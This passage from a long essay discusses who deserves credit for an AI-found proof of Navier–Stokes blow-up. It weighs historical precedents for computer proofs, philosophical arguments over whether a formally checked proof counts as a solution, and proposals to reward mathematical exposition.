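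Some mathematicians would list the machine as an author. Doron Zeilberger of Rutgers University has published with his computer since the 1980s under the name Shalosh B. Ekhad, Hebrew for "three B one", after an early machine of his, the AT&T 3B1. The name has even appeared alone on a paper. Timothy Chow, in a discussion preserved in the Zulip Chat Archive (2025), calls it Zeilberger's "trusty co-author". The joke did no harm because everybody knew that Zeilberger had written the programs and would take responsibility for them. Listing a commercial model as an author would advertise a product without telling readers whom to ask about the work. A short statement at the end of the paper would be better. In its statement, OpenAI could name the model that found the argument, the people who chose the problems and prompted the agents, the model that wrote the Lean proof, and whoever edited the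 manuscript and is responsible for its references.

### The four-colour theorem and the Robbins conjecture

Computers had helped settle famous problems before, and mathematicians had little doubt then about whom to credit. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken of the University of Illinois proved the four-colour theorem, that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that countries sharing a border differ. They listed nearly 1,500 small arrangements of countries, at least one of which must occur in any smallest map that needs a fifth colour. A computer then took about 1,200 hours to check that a map containing any of these arrangements can be coloured with four colours if the smaller maps can, which meant that no smallest map needing a fifth colour could exist.

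Appel and Haken were the authors because the plan was theirs, although they owed much of it to the German mathematician Heinrich Heesch, whom they credited. The paper on the computer checks has a third author, John Koch, a graduate student who wrote programs for them. Appel and Haken did not list the computer as an author, even though it had contributed more than arithmetic. They recalled in Scientific American in 1977 that, at an earlier stage of the work, their program began to find cleverer strategies than they would have tried, and that "in a sense it had surpassed its creators" in parts of the task. They also took responsibility for the result, repairing a mistake that a student found in the part they had done by hand and publishing a corrected version as a book in 1989.

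The Robbins conjecture is closer to the Navier–Stokes case, because the machine found the argument itself. In the 1930s Herbert Robbins asked whether three laws are enough to imply all the rules of Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". Two of the laws say that the order and grouping of terms joined by "or" don't matter. Writing + for "or" and n for "not", the third is

n(n(x + y) + n(x + n(y))) = x.

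Alfred Tarski and other logicians failed to settle the question. In October 1996 a program called EQP found a proof after about eight days of computing. William McCune of Argonne National Laboratory had written EQP, chosen its search strategies and run it. He published the solution as sole author and stated in the summary that the program had found the proof automatically. He also relied on and cited a theorem by Steve Winker, who had shown that a simpler condition would be enough.

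McCune's paper is a good precedent for naming a machine's contribution without making the machine an author, but it doesn't apply easily to OpenAI. EQP combined equations according to rules McCune had written, and it could print every step from the three laws to the result. It did not take ideas from papers. Winker's idea reached the proof through McCune, as Heesch's had reached the four-colour proof through Appel and Haken, so in both cases a person knew what to cite. OpenAI's model could bring in other people's ideas from its training or from the pages its agents read, without anyone at the company recognising them.

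McCune also built the program, ran the search and wrote the paper himself, so a reader with a question about any of it knew whom to ask. OpenAI divided those jobs among several models and an unknown number of employees. If some of its researchers did for this proof what McCune did for his, they have a good claim to authorship, but only OpenAI can say who they are.

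## "After Math": whether a checked answer is a solution

In "After Math", De Toffoli and Duede argue that a certified answer isn't yet a solution. They accept that the Lean version makes OpenAI's theorem certain, and they praise it as "a genuine and important contribution". But they deny that the proof solves the problem, which arguments about who should sign it take for granted.

### Two assumptions

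De Toffoli and Duede wrote the essay against the idea that AI has "solved" mathematics, or soon will, as many people say of chess and Go. In their view the idea rests on two assumptions: that AI really did solve a problem in mathematics, and that mathematics is only about solving problems. They reject both. Their case against the first runs roughly as follows:

1. Solving a mathematical problem takes a proof that is both logically correct and intelligible.
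2. OpenAI has given mathematicians a logically correct proof, but not an intelligible one.
3. OpenAI has therefore produced an answer, not a solution.

"After Math" compares OpenAI's answer, that the equations can break down, with 42, which a computer in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* gives as the answer to life, the universe and everything. It acknowledges that OpenAI's Lean proof and manuscript amount to much more than a "yes".

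The evidence in "After Math" for the second premise is too weak to support its conclusion. "After Math" says only that it is "not clear" so far that OpenAI's result offers what mathematicians expect from an intelligible proof. Hardly anyone could have digested 166 pages in four days, so on 12 September it was reasonable to doubt that OpenAI had solved the problem in the sense "After Math" intends, but not to deny it outright. The premise needs to be tested against what experts have since made of the manuscript.

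"After Math" argues against the second assumption on the grounds that mathematicians also develop concepts, ask new questions, connect distant areas and teach. It concludes that even a perfectly intelligible AI proof would not mean that AI had solved mathematics. Lorenzo Pareschi, in *Oltre la dimostrazione* ("Beyond Proof"), makes a similar point about the same announcement, saying that people still have to formulate the questions, choose the models and work out what the answers mean. For Navier–Stokes, someone has to decide what it means that the model breaks down when real fluids don't. This is hard to dispute, but it has little bearing on credit for a particular theorem, because a company can deserve credit for solving one problem even if mathematics involves much more than solving problems.

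### The comparison with chess and Go

Buckmaster had compared the use of AI in his own work to Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov. De Toffoli and Duede ask whether mathematicians should then do as chess players did and keep playing. They see some truth in that suggestion, and they draw on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, who separates the aim of a game from the purpose of playing it. Somebody wins at Twister, but people don't play it to win. A person who plays a fine game of Go and loses can also still have achieved something.

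A mathematician could likewise keep proving theorems that a machine proves faster, because the struggle itself has value. De Toffoli and Duede call this "an unnecessary retreat", because it means accepting that mathematics is a game that machines are winning, a description they would rather reject. A computer's win at chess settles everything the game was meant to settle, but after a computer proves a theorem, mathematicians can still ask why it is true and whether the reason applies elsewhere.

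Credit depends partly on what mathematics is compared to. A chess player gets full credit for a win even if nobody understands the winning moves. If mathematics worked the same way, OpenAI would have earned full credit as soon as Lean accepted the proof.

### Logical and intelligible proof

A machine can check a logical proof without understanding it, while an intelligible proof lets mathematicians see why the theorem is true. "After Math" cites William Thurston's essay "On Proof and Progress in Mathematics" (1994) for the view that mathematicians want this kind of understanding. As Collas (2026) notes, Thurston asked how mathematicians advance human understanding of mathematics rather than how they prove theorems. Avigad (2026), in *Mathematical Understanding*, uses as an epigraph Thurston's remark that mathematicians are not trying to meet "some abstract production quota".

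For most of history, checking a proof and understanding it went together. No mathematician could write a long, complicated valid proof without grasping some of the ideas behind it, and colleagues checked the logic mainly to confirm that an argument they already partly understood worked. An AI system doesn't have the same limits, so it may produce a valid proof from which no human can extract an idea. Earlier programs had done this on a smaller scale. When EQP proved the Robbins conjecture in 1996, its chain of equations gave readers little sense of why the result held.

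De Toffoli and Duede consider the opposite failure just as serious. In 1993 the mathematical physicist Arthur Jaffe and the topologist Frank Quinn complained in print about mathematicians who announce insights without proving them. One of their examples was Thurston's theorem that a large class of three-dimensional spaces can be cut into pieces with standard geometries. Thurston hadn't published a full proof, and Jaffe and Quinn thought his claim had become "a roadblock rather than an inspiration", because others couldn't safely build on it and could expect little credit for filling the gaps. De Toffoli and Duede also mention Thomas Hales, who proved Kepler's conjecture that no arrangement of equal balls is denser than a greengrocer's stack of oranges. The proof was so hard to check that Hales started a project to formalise it.

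Thurston's 1994 essay, written partly as a reply to Jaffe and Quinn, tells a story relevant to OpenAI's case. In the 1970s he quickly proved a series of theorems about foliations, which divide a space into layers like the pages of a book. Other mathematicians then began to leave the subject and advised students not to enter it, because they thought he was finishing it off. He came to believe that outsiders had found his writing style hard to learn from, and that his colleagues had wanted understanding more than answers.

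This is a close human precedent for the harm De Toffoli and Duede fear. But nobody withheld credit for those theorems, and Thurston won a Fields Medal in 1982. His experience supports their account of what mathematicians want from a proof, but not the idea that a proof must provide it to earn credit.

### What the definition implies for credit

If solving a problem requires an intelligible proof, part of the credit for solving Navier–Stokes seems to remain open. This is an inference from De Toffoli and Duede's definition. OpenAI would get credit for the logical proof, and whoever made the argument intelligible would share credit for the solution, rather than just being thanked for a helpful explanation.

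Jaffe and Quinn proposed a mirror image of this arrangement, in which a major share of the credit is reserved for whoever makes another person's insight rigorous. They argued that people have little reason to do that work if whoever announced the insight has already taken all the credit. The same reasoning applies to a mathematician who spends months extracting the insight from a machine's rigorous proof. It shows that the profession should reward such work, but the reward could be a separate credit for exposition.

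How much credit remains for later work, if any, also depends on what the machine's proof contains. If the ideas are there but badly explained, a later author who recovers them deserves credit as an expositor. If the proof contains only valid steps with no graspable idea behind them, someone who finds a simple reason for the theorem has made a discovery and might deserve as much credit as the machine's owner.

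### How experts found the manuscript

The early reviews were harsh. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), published two weeks after the announcement, the Oxford mathematician James Maynard said it had been hard to extract "any human understanding" from the proof. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who uses AI in his own research, said that "the paper is not written for humans" and that it could help the field only after serious rewriting. Buckmaster called it "a terribly written paper" and was about as critical of his own.

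Gómez-Serrano also said that the manuscript doesn't show readers which parts are important, which are routine, or how an idea in one place feeds into another. These complaints fit the philosophical account in Hamami and Morris's *Understanding in Mathematics* (2023), which holds that understanding a proof means rationally reconstructing the plan behind it. They base their notion of a plan partly on Michael Bratman's work on how people organise their actions. Readers can confirm every line of a proof themselves, or rely on Lean to do it, and still have to work out why its author needed a certain function on page 30.

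Lei and Ren have since recovered much of the plan in two papers. The first, which appeared in September, builds the collapsing vortex so that only two things are left over: an "admissible stress", which is missing momentum of a kind the pulses can supply, and a "flat" remainder, which vanishes faster than any power of the time left before blow-up. The second, which appeared in November, adds the pulses and corrects the errors they cause. A reader who knows this division can answer many of Gómez-Serrano's questions and see why the vortex needs its peculiar shape.

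Since Lei and Ren claim no original contribution, they evidently found these ideas in OpenAI's proof. The proof was therefore intelligible, although the text OpenAI published was nearly unreadable. De Toffoli and Duede worry about formal proofs "that float free from any intelligible proof". OpenAI's proof is not one of these, though they could hardly have known that in September. The remaining credit for Navier–Stokes is therefore mostly for exposition, and a good deal of it already belongs to Lei and Ren.

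### What mathematicians have done with it

Avigad argues that a theory of mathematical understanding should be a theory of abilities. On this view, the test of whether mathematicians understand the proof is what they can now do that they couldn't before.

Mathematicians could use the result almost at once. Cao, Chi and Nie (2026) showed in *Density of Forces Producing Navier–Stokes Blowup* how to change any smooth flow slightly so that it blows up by a chosen time. They bring the fluid to rest in a small region and put a shrunken copy of OpenAI's blow-up there. The two flows don't overlap, so neither disturbs the other, and the total force stays smooth.

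The shrinking also makes the added force small in one sense. Shrinking a solution's lengths by a factor λ at the same viscosity divides its duration by λ² and multiplies its speed by λ and its force by λ³. We can measure a force by the size of its derivatives of order s, added up over time. The force's greater strength then contributes a factor of λ³, its steeper variation λ^s, its smaller volume λ^(−3/2) and its shorter duration λ^(−2). The product is λ^(s−1/2), which goes to zero as λ grows if s is less than 1/2. This is the threshold in the theorem. For a fluid that starts at rest, forces that cause a blow-up lie arbitrarily close to every smooth force exactly when s is below 1/2.

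Cao and colleagues treat OpenAI's flow as a finished object that they can shrink and move. Someone could follow their argument without knowing why the vortex collapses. This is a difficulty for De Toffoli and Duede, who associate further progress with intelligible proof, because knowing only that a blow-up exists was enough to prove something new.

Other papers suggest closer reading. *Finite-time blowup of the Euler equation without forcing* (2026), a single-author paper from October, cites OpenAI's Euler manuscript almost section by section. Lei and Ren's first paper cites a September paper, co-written by Vicol, on the regularity of nearly symmetrical Navier–Stokes flows when the force is analytic. A force is analytic if a power series describes it near every point. OpenAI's force can't be analytic, because it is zero outside a bounded region, and an analytic function that is zero throughout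 a region is zero everywhere. So within weeks, specialists had begun to ask how much the result depends on the kind of force that Clay's conditions allow.

A harder test is whether anyone can use the oscillating pulses to solve a different problem. Neither Lei and Ren's papers nor Cao and colleagues' theorem does this. Buckmaster told NPR that understanding the equations more deeply would probably lead to new tools for studying complicated flows, and eventually to better models of turbulence and of the lift on aircraft. Mathematicians can now explain the proof, but they are still a long way from these advances.

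Specialists have digested other AI proofs at a similar pace. OpenAI disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture in May, and the feed aggregator TagTeam lists a 3 July post by Tao called "A digestion of unit distance constructions". In October OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns problems that computers cannot solve efficiently, even approximately. Dana Moshkovitz of the University of Texas at Austin spent weeks on the write-up with several other specialists and an OpenAI model. According to the announcement of her talk in Planet Musings (2026), a collection of blog posts, she found that the innovation was one new construction of a code, and identified two further ingredients that are interesting in their own right.

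It is less certain that specialists can keep this up. In a post of 17 September, also in Planet Musings, Timothy Gowers considered a future with 1,000 important AI results a year. If these were spread evenly across mathematics, most groups of specialists would have about 30 to understand, which he thought would be a big task but not necessarily an impossible one. Less than three weeks later, OpenAI released 722 preprints at once. Not all of them were important, but at Gowers's ratio each group would have about 22 to understand. The Navier–Stokes proof found willing readers because the problem was famous, so De Toffoli and Duede's worry is more realistic for the hundreds of results that weren't famous.

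### Whether solving requires understanding

De Toffoli and Duede's remaining premise, the first, conflicts with ordinary usage. Quanta Magazine put "solved" in its headline on the day of the announcement. NPR's headline combined "solved" with "learned nothing", and few readers would see a contradiction in that. On 3 September, two days after OpenAI had secretly started its search, Tao warned that a company might find a proof in secret through enormous computation. eChai's *The Navier-Stokes Week AI* (2026) summarises the outcome he feared as a problem "technically solved" with almost nothing added to mathematics. "Technically" expresses disappointment, but the problem still counts as solved.

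Mathematicians have applied the word "solution" to earlier computer proofs. In 1998 Bernd Dahn published a more readable proof of the Robbins conjecture, and its title calls it a revision of McCune's "computer-generated solution". Thurston, on whom De Toffoli and Duede rely, thought the controversy over the four-colour theorem reflected a wish for human understanding rather than much doubt about the proof, but he still wrote that Appel and Haken had completed a proof.

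De Toffoli and Duede can reply that they are recommending a standard for "really" solving a problem, whatever people usually say. In support, they quote the Clay Mathematics Institute's explanation of why it asks for a proof about Navier–Stokes: "Because a proof gives not only certitude, but also understanding." The quotation explains why Clay wanted a proof, but it doesn't make understanding a condition of having one. Fefferman's official description asks for a proof of one of four statements without requiring that it be easy to follow. The quotation is better evidence for their account of the history, since whoever wrote it assumed that understanding would come with any proof.

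Human proofs that are difficult to follow make the recommendation harder to accept. Grigori Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture in three terse papers in 2002 and 2003, and several teams of experts needed until 2006 to write out the details. Mathematicians credit Perelman with solving the problem and the teams with explaining his solution. If a problem remains unsolved until its proof is easy to understand, the Poincaré conjecture was still open in 2004, and the teams that explained the proof helped to solve it.

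Perelman understood his own argument and could lecture on it, while nobody at OpenAI had worked out the vortex. De Toffoli and Duede could therefore require only that a proof be understandable, however badly written. That would protect Perelman's credit. But Lei and Ren understood OpenAI's proof, so by this milder standard OpenAI had solved Navier–Stokes on 8 September. A stricter standard, requiring that the community already understand the proof, would deny OpenAI the solution, but it would also deny Perelman his for several years. It would also make Lei and Ren co-solvers of a Millennium problem, which is much more than they ask for.

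Human authors have sometimes lost credit because their proofs were obscure, but usually because colleagues couldn't confirm that the proofs were right. In 1952 Kurt Heegner, a German schoolteacher and radio engineer, published a solution to a problem about number systems that went back to Gauss. Experts found the paper hard to follow and believed that it had a serious gap. After Heegner died in 1965, Harold Stark showed that the argument was essentially correct, and mathematicians now attach Heegner's name to the theorem. A Lean proof would have removed the main reason for doubting Heegner, and it removes the same reason for withholding credit from OpenAI.

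Understanding is also a poor basis for deciding who was first because, unlike a Lean check, a community's understanding of a proof can't be dated to a particular day. Philosophers who have recently tried to define mathematical understanding also disagree about what it is, as an essay in the Boston Review points out. Lei and Ren may already have done enough under Hamami and Morris's definition, but under Avigad's, one would want to see what else mathematicians can do with the pulses.

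### Correctness and value

Weatherall and Wolfson (2026), a philosopher and a mathematician at the University of California, Irvine, ask what makes a proof valuable, and so avoid the word "solution." They call a proof correct if someone could translate it into a formal system such as Lean's. A proof has "epistemic value" if it is well suited to the roles that proofs play, and should play, in mathematicians' pursuit of knowledge. They argue that correctness is neither necessary nor sufficient for epistemic value.

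The claim that correctness isn't sufficient supports De Toffoli and Duede, since a correct proof that no one can learn from serves mathematicians badly in most of those roles. But they think a genuine solution must be correct as well as intelligible, so the claim that correctness isn't necessary contradicts their view. Alfred Kempe's failed proof of the four-colour theorem illustrates Weatherall and Wolfson's point. Kempe published it in 1879, and Percy Heawood found the mistake eleven years later. But Heawood used Kempe's method to prove that five colours are enough, and Appel and Haken developed the method further in their own proof.

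De Toffoli had earlier coined the term "simil-proof" for an argument that has no obvious errors but may turn out to be wrong. She asked whether such an argument can justify belief. Weatherall and Wolfson say that justification isn't their main concern, so an argument can be valuable in their sense even after everyone knows it fails.

"After Math" offers a better way to assign credit than an all-or-nothing definition of solving. Kempe gets credit for a fruitful method but not for proving the four-colour theorem. OpenAI gets credit for proving that a smooth force can make a viscous fluid blow up. The theorem already counts as proved, and any credit for new ideas in the proof can grow as mathematicians find uses for them.

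### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November, Alpöge announced an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium problem, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. De Toffoli and Duede extended their argument to this proof in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. The headline has "proof" in quotation marks, and the magazine's introduction credits them with a "radical new definition" of the word. Their own text is milder, referring to "an AI proof" without quotation marks and describing formal proofs as a widely accepted ideal that mathematicians may now want to rethink.

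De Toffoli and Duede also argue that a proof gives people reasons to believe a theorem that don't depend on trusting anyone's word. In principle, a reader can go through the argument alone and see that it is right. They explain that an ordinary proof is convincing, despite its gaps and small mistakes, because mathematicians could convert it into a complete formal one. But they warn that the formal version is "no panacea for error".

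A Lean proof doesn't require anyone to take OpenAI's or Alpöge's word, though, because anyone with a suitable computer can run the check again. They still have to trust the software and the wording of the theorem in code, but that is more like trusting a measuring instrument than believing a witness. De Toffoli and Duede also concede that mathematicians routinely trust each other when they borrow results from outside their own field. Readers of a purely formal proof do lose the chance to see why the theorem is true, but that doesn't make their belief in it unjustified.

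The Riemann hypothesis is also a bad example of an empty triumph. For more than a century, mathematicians have proved theorems of the form "if the Riemann hypothesis is true, then …". A proof of the hypothesis would establish all those conclusions, even if nobody understood it. The answer to Navier–Stokes alone has fewer consequences, since engineers will go on using the equations as before, so more of that proof's value lies in its ideas. De Toffoli and Duede's contrast between answers and solutions therefore fits some problems much better than others.

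### Understanding as the goal of mathematics

Many mathematicians share De Toffoli and Duede's priorities. The day before "After Math" appeared, 25 Fields medallists published a letter describing problem-solving as "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. Gowers, also a Fields medallist, declined to sign it. He argued that some mathematicians solve problems in order to understand, while others, including him, seek understanding in order to solve problems, and he didn't want to tell the second group that their temperament was wrong. For mathematicians in that group, OpenAI's theorem is a large part of what people were after, not just raw material for a solution.

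András Juhász argues that people outside the profession have no reason to prefer a purely human solution. Most people can't follow either kind of proof, so a theorem that only a machine understands looks the same to them as one that forty specialists understand. The public does have an interest in what those specialists can do next, such as developing the better models of turbulence that Buckmaster hopes for, but it has no reason to care whether a person or a machine makes that possible.

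Under De Toffoli and Duede's definition, too, an AI can write the proof, as long as human mathematicians can understand it. Gowers calls the poor write-ups "almost certainly a temporary annoyance". An anonymous early-career researcher whose post appears in Planet Musings has used GPT for more than a year to explain proofs step by step and finds it excellent. The researcher agrees that mathematics is about understanding, but finds the slogan useless to someone who needs to know how to get tenure. If an OpenAI model had written up the vortex proof as clearly as Lei and Ren did, the company would have met De Toffoli and Duede's definition by itself, and a human explainer could have claimed no credit for solving Navier–Stokes.

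## Credit for explaining a proof

OpenAI's manuscript wasn't very clear, so other people had to explain it. Mathematicians have traditionally given much less credit for explaining a theorem than for proving one. Since the spring of 2026, several have argued that this custom no longer makes sense.

### Why theorems earned the credit

Five days after OpenAI's announcement, Bryna Kra of Northwestern University described the old system of credit in a guest post on Tao's blog. Stange and Harriss (2026) summarise her argument in *Illustration beyond Proof*. Mathematicians wanted to reward understanding, but it is hard to measure, so they gave jobs and prizes for theorems. This worked because deep theorems were scarce and difficult, and hardly anyone could prove one without thinking deeply.

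Theorems are also easy to attribute, because a statement either has a proof or doesn't, and the first paper to prove it has a date and a list of authors. A hiring committee that can't follow the argument can still see that a candidate did something other people had tried and failed to do.

In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) illustrates the system's costs with an example from his own career in algebra. In one preprint, the hard part was finding the right definitions, after which the main theorem needed only a few pages. He never submitted the preprint to a journal, but he then used one of its definitions to settle a well-known conjecture, which made his reputation. Bessis calls the version of himself who solved the conjecture "a social parasite" of the one who wrote the definitions, whom he considers a much better mathematician. He blames an unwritten code under which mathematicians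 get no credit for definitions and lose standing for explaining other people's work. He quotes G. H. Hardy, who called exposition "work for second-rate minds".

Bessis eventually got his reward because he both invented the definitions and proved the theorem. *The Fall of the Theorem Economy*, an anonymous interactive commentary on his essay, repeats his comparison of a solved conjecture to a cryptographic proof. In this comparison, the solution showed that the solver had found a new idea, even to people who couldn't judge the idea itself.

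AI breaks this link. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, write that language models can now produce a decent and sometimes excellent result within an hour, with little or no human help. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of the mathematicians who understood a subject deeply could once prove a certain kind of theorem in a year, but only one in fifty of the others could. A committee that saw such a theorem should have multiplied by 25 its odds that the author understood the subject deeply. If everyone can get the theorem from a model, submitting it is no longer evidence of understanding, and the odds should stay the same.

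Proofs that take little effort to produce also reduce the reward for whoever works on them afterwards. Bessis once announced a theorem as a remark on the last slide of a talk, hoping that somebody younger would write it up, and later realised that he had "killed the incentive" for anyone to do so. The same thing happened on a larger scale when the company Math Inc used AI to produce a Lean version of the sphere-packing theorems for which Maryna Viazovska had won a Fields Medal. Other Lean users could hardly reuse its 200,000 lines. According to the commentary, Patrick Massot, an expert on formal proofs, warned that nobody would get recognition for cleaning it up.

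### Sanderson's "motivated explanation"

Grant Sanderson, who makes mathematics videos for the public, proposes in *If math is more than proof* (2026) that a new and compelling "motivated explanation" should earn academic credit similar to what a new proof of an open problem has earned in the past. He means any work whose main aim is to answer the question "how would you think of that?" Such work may be readable only by experts.

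A proof usually starts with definitions and works out their consequences, while a motivated explanation introduces a definition only after the reader has seen the problem it addresses. Every statement in a proof has to be correct, but an explanation may start from a natural idea that is slightly wrong, show where it fails and fix it. Michael Nielsen calls this kind of story "discovery fiction", because the real discovery may have happened quite differently. Besides showing that a theorem is true, as a proof does, an explanation should make clear why anyone would ask the question and what the answer is useful for.

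Sanderson recognises a good explanation by going through the text and asking of each new idea whether the reader can see where it came from. He chose the word "motivated" over "lucid" because a reader can more easily check whether a text is motivated than whether it is clear. He admits that the answer isn't quite a yes or no, and that "there will never be Lean for motivated explanations".

Sanderson wants to raise the status of this work both because the link between proofs and understanding has broken and because mathematicians need to show outsiders what they contribute. People who see mathematicians celebrate mainly proofs may understandably conclude that a proof-generating machine makes mathematicians obsolete.

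These reasons support giving explanation more credit, but not necessarily as much as proof. The case for similar credit depends on how people choose their work. Gowers spent about half his working time for five years editing *The Princeton Companion to Mathematics*, which Sanderson considers one of the best collections of motivated explanations. Gowers has said that he probably wouldn't have been offered the job without his Fields Medal. Someone without a medal or a permanent post who could either explain an important proof or prove a minor theorem will sensibly choose the theorem as long as it earns more credit.

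Buckmaster has reached a similar view, although he has his own claim to priority to protect. In *Mathematics is a subject for the young* (2026), he declares that the race to be first to solve a famous problem is over. According to Alonso's *Review of «Mathematics is a subject for the young»* (2026), Buckmaster wants credit to depend on good exposition, collaboration and new methods instead of speed or journal prestige.

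### Deciding what matters

Mark Braverman of Princeton University is more concerned with who sets the standard than with any one kind of work. In *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, Braverman (2026) argues that mathematicians own their subject by deciding what matters in it. They used to base that decision largely on the difficulty of the problems, so a lemma was important if it helped solve a famous one. Now that machines can get past technical obstacles on demand, mathematicians have to say openly which questions deserve attention, and why.

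Critics may call this moving the goalposts. Braverman replies that moving them is part of the job, because nature doesn't fix a theorem's importance. Most theorems have no direct practical use, and people value them for other reasons. If somebody invented alchemy at noon and the price of gold collapsed by dinner, he writes, nobody would accuse appraisers of moving the goalposts.

The comparison justifies giving less credit for proofs from now on. It is less convincing as a defence of mathematicians' independence, because buyers set the price of gold, whereas mathematicians would be judging the value of their own work.

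Etingof and Gerovitch concede that a model might also become better than people at choosing questions. Braverman answers that no machine can decide what matters to *us*, however good its suggestions are. That is true, but people could still get used to accepting whatever a machine suggests, so he adds that mathematicians can judge credibly only if plenty of them keep doing mathematics themselves.

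For Navier–Stokes, Braverman's argument highlights a human contribution made before the search. Fefferman and the Clay institute had decided that a breakdown with a smooth force would count as an answer, which is a large part of why OpenAI's theorem was famous on the day it appeared. Mathematicians can now decide that the unforced problem is the one worth pursuing, but that doesn't take away the credit for answering the question they had asked.

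### Making the vortex teachable

A mathematician without a permanent job might spend a year turning OpenAI's manuscript into a course of lectures. Lei and Ren have already separated the vortex from the pulses, so she wouldn't have to discover the proof's plan. Her task would be to make each step look like something a good student might have tried.

She could start with the idea that fails, which is to take any shrinking vortex and use whatever the equations leave over as the force. Her students calculate this force and find that it becomes infinite. They look for a vortex in which the large terms cancel, and find one that works in the core but not in the ring around it. The ring lacks momentum, so they need something that transports momentum without changing the average flow, and they try small oscillations. But reversing an oscillation doesn't reverse what it transports, so oscillations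 can supply only some kinds of missing momentum, and the students have to reshape the vortex. She defines Lei and Ren's "admissible stress" only after this, when the students already know what it is for.

Sanderson's test would show her where the lectures are still weak. For example, the vortex's height shrinks slightly more slowly than its radius, by an amount that depends on the small number h. If she simply announces h at the start, a student can check every later line and still not know why anyone would introduce it.

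Under present custom, she would be the author of her lecture notes but not of the proof, and would have no claim to priority. People who learned from the notes would thank and cite her, and might invite her to speak. A hiring committee would probably still prefer a rival who had spent the year proving a respectable new theorem. If she shortened one of the estimates, she would benefit from publishing that as a research paper, even if the rest of the lectures were far more useful. The American Mathematical Society gives a Steele Prize for exposition, but such prizes usually come too late to help anyone get a first job.

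By custom, mathematicians give more credit for finding a different argument than for explaining an existing one. Stange and Harriss describe how GPT-6 Astra, prompted by Ioannis Tsiokos, found a single solid shape whose copies fill space but never in a regularly repeating pattern. Tsiokos's paper about it was 61 pages long, and he said he could follow the geometric intuition but not the mathematics itself. Chaim Goodman-Strauss later reduced the argument to an eight-page proof that relies on a picture of arrows that have to match. Mathematicians can credit his work as research because it contains a proof in a classical style. The lecturer explains OpenAI's own proof, and so has no new proof to show.

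Under Sanderson's proposal, the committee would treat the lectures as her main achievement and weigh them much as it would a proof of an open problem. According to Alonso's *Reseña de «If math is more than proof»* (2026), Sanderson also imagines mathematicians taking open problems of exposition as seriously as other open problems, and departments counting good textbooks when they hire. The lecturer would still have no share in OpenAI's priority, and explaining the solution to a Millennium problem should not earn her the credit due for solving one. The committee should ask how hard the explanation was to find and what other people can do with it. An equally good explanation of an obscure proof should count for as much.

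Calegari would want her to explore new questions as well as explain the proof. He points to the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Daniel Gorenstein announced, somewhat prematurely, that it was complete in 1983, and many mathematicians lost interest in the subject. Gorenstein, Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon still set out to rewrite the enormous proof. Calegari wants similar efforts for the papers OpenAI released in October, but thinks that tidying up alone would be "a fairly thankless task". He wants departments to hire people who also look for what remains to be explored. For her, that might mean using the pulses on another equation.

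### Judging and dating an explanation

Two competent readers can disagree about whether her lectures are good, and a committee might reward charm or a friend's style. But committees that judge theorems face much the same difficulty. Lean can confirm that a theorem is true but not that it is interesting, so mathematicians already rely on expert opinion to judge interest. The commentary on Bessis's essay quotes him telling mathematicians not to be "afraid of subjectivity". A department could also get better evidence by giving the lectures to graduate students and then asking them to adapt the argument to a slightly different flow.

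Dates are a harder problem, since nobody can name the day a proof became clear. This matters less than it would for a theorem, where only the first proof deserves credit, because a second explanation can also deserve credit if it helps readers who couldn't follow the first.

The value of an explanation or a new concept can also take decades to show. Avigad (2026) recounts in *The Future of Mathematics* that Bernhard Riemann's lecture on the foundations of geometry, published in 1868, struck the young Felix Klein and others as "dark and difficult to understand". Mathematicians now admire its clarity. A committee that has to fill a post this year can't wait that long, so it will sometimes misjudge the value of explanations, probably more often than it misjudges theorems.

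### If models explain well too

Lecturers may soon have to compete with AI in explaining mathematics, as mathematicians now do in proving theorems. *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics* (2026) describes a mathematician already using AI to prepare teaching notes and summarise recent developments. Idrissi (2026) writes in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)* that he asks models to explain unfamiliar mathematics, though he finds that they still need considerable supervision.

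Guo (2026), in *Evaluating mathematical merit*, proposes a harsh rule that subtracts from a human contribution everything standard AI tools can reproduce, even if a person did it by hand. If a model could write equally good lectures, the lecturer would get no credit for the text. Guo would still credit her for a decisive observation or for organising a theory. A fair version of the rule would have to use the tools available when she did the work, or her credit would shrink as models improved.

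This objection exposes a weakness in Sanderson's proposal. Once a model can write an explanation, the explanation is no better a sign than a proof that its author understands something. Etingof and Gerovitch propose a more durable remedy: judging candidates by talks, discussion, oral examination and mentoring as well as papers. A committee could ask the lecturer what would go wrong if the pulses were twice as fine. If she could answer such questions, it would matter less who had drafted the notes. But oral assessment favours confident speakers and people who can afford to travel.

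### Whose interests the change would serve

Mathematicians invite suspicion when they propose new standards for credit just as machines meet the old ones. Alonso's *Reseña de «Disgusted by AI?»* (2026) reports Marcus Zibrowius's view that the profession has in practice rewarded whoever proves a result first, and that mathematicians are upset because AI does better under those rules than they do. Sanderson admits that a cynic could read his proposal as "shamelessly self-elevating", but points out that his career and funding lie outside academia. The view that the purpose of mathematics is understanding also predates competition from machines. Thurston defended it in 1994.

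Even a sincere belief can cost other people money. Shalit (2026), in *What's not new*, observes that even some of the most celebrated results in pure mathematics matter only to a handful of other mathematicians. An explanation of such a result may have no larger audience. On cost, Braverman replies that the whole academic research community in the United States has only about 8,000 people. He also thinks that society needs many people with mathematical training, in government and industry as well as universities, to stay in charge of machines that do most of the thinking. This is a good reason to pay for teaching, and to favour a lecturer over a rival who proves a new theorem that nobody reads.

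Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, offers a more traditional defence. He has no doubt that mathematicians who understood the new ideas in OpenAI's October papers could do many new things with them, some of practical value. His one exception is that people may be happy to leave the understanding and the applications to AI as well. If models come to do both reliably, the public will get the practical benefits without the lecturer, and the case for paying her will rest on teaching and on keeping people in control.

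## Dividing the credit and the Clay prize

Most kinds of credit can be given to one contributor without reducing anyone else's. Citing Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa doesn't reduce OpenAI's credit, and a good set of lectures on the vortex doesn't reduce the credit due to either. But prize money given to one person can't also go to another, so splitting a prize fairly requires some way of comparing contributions.

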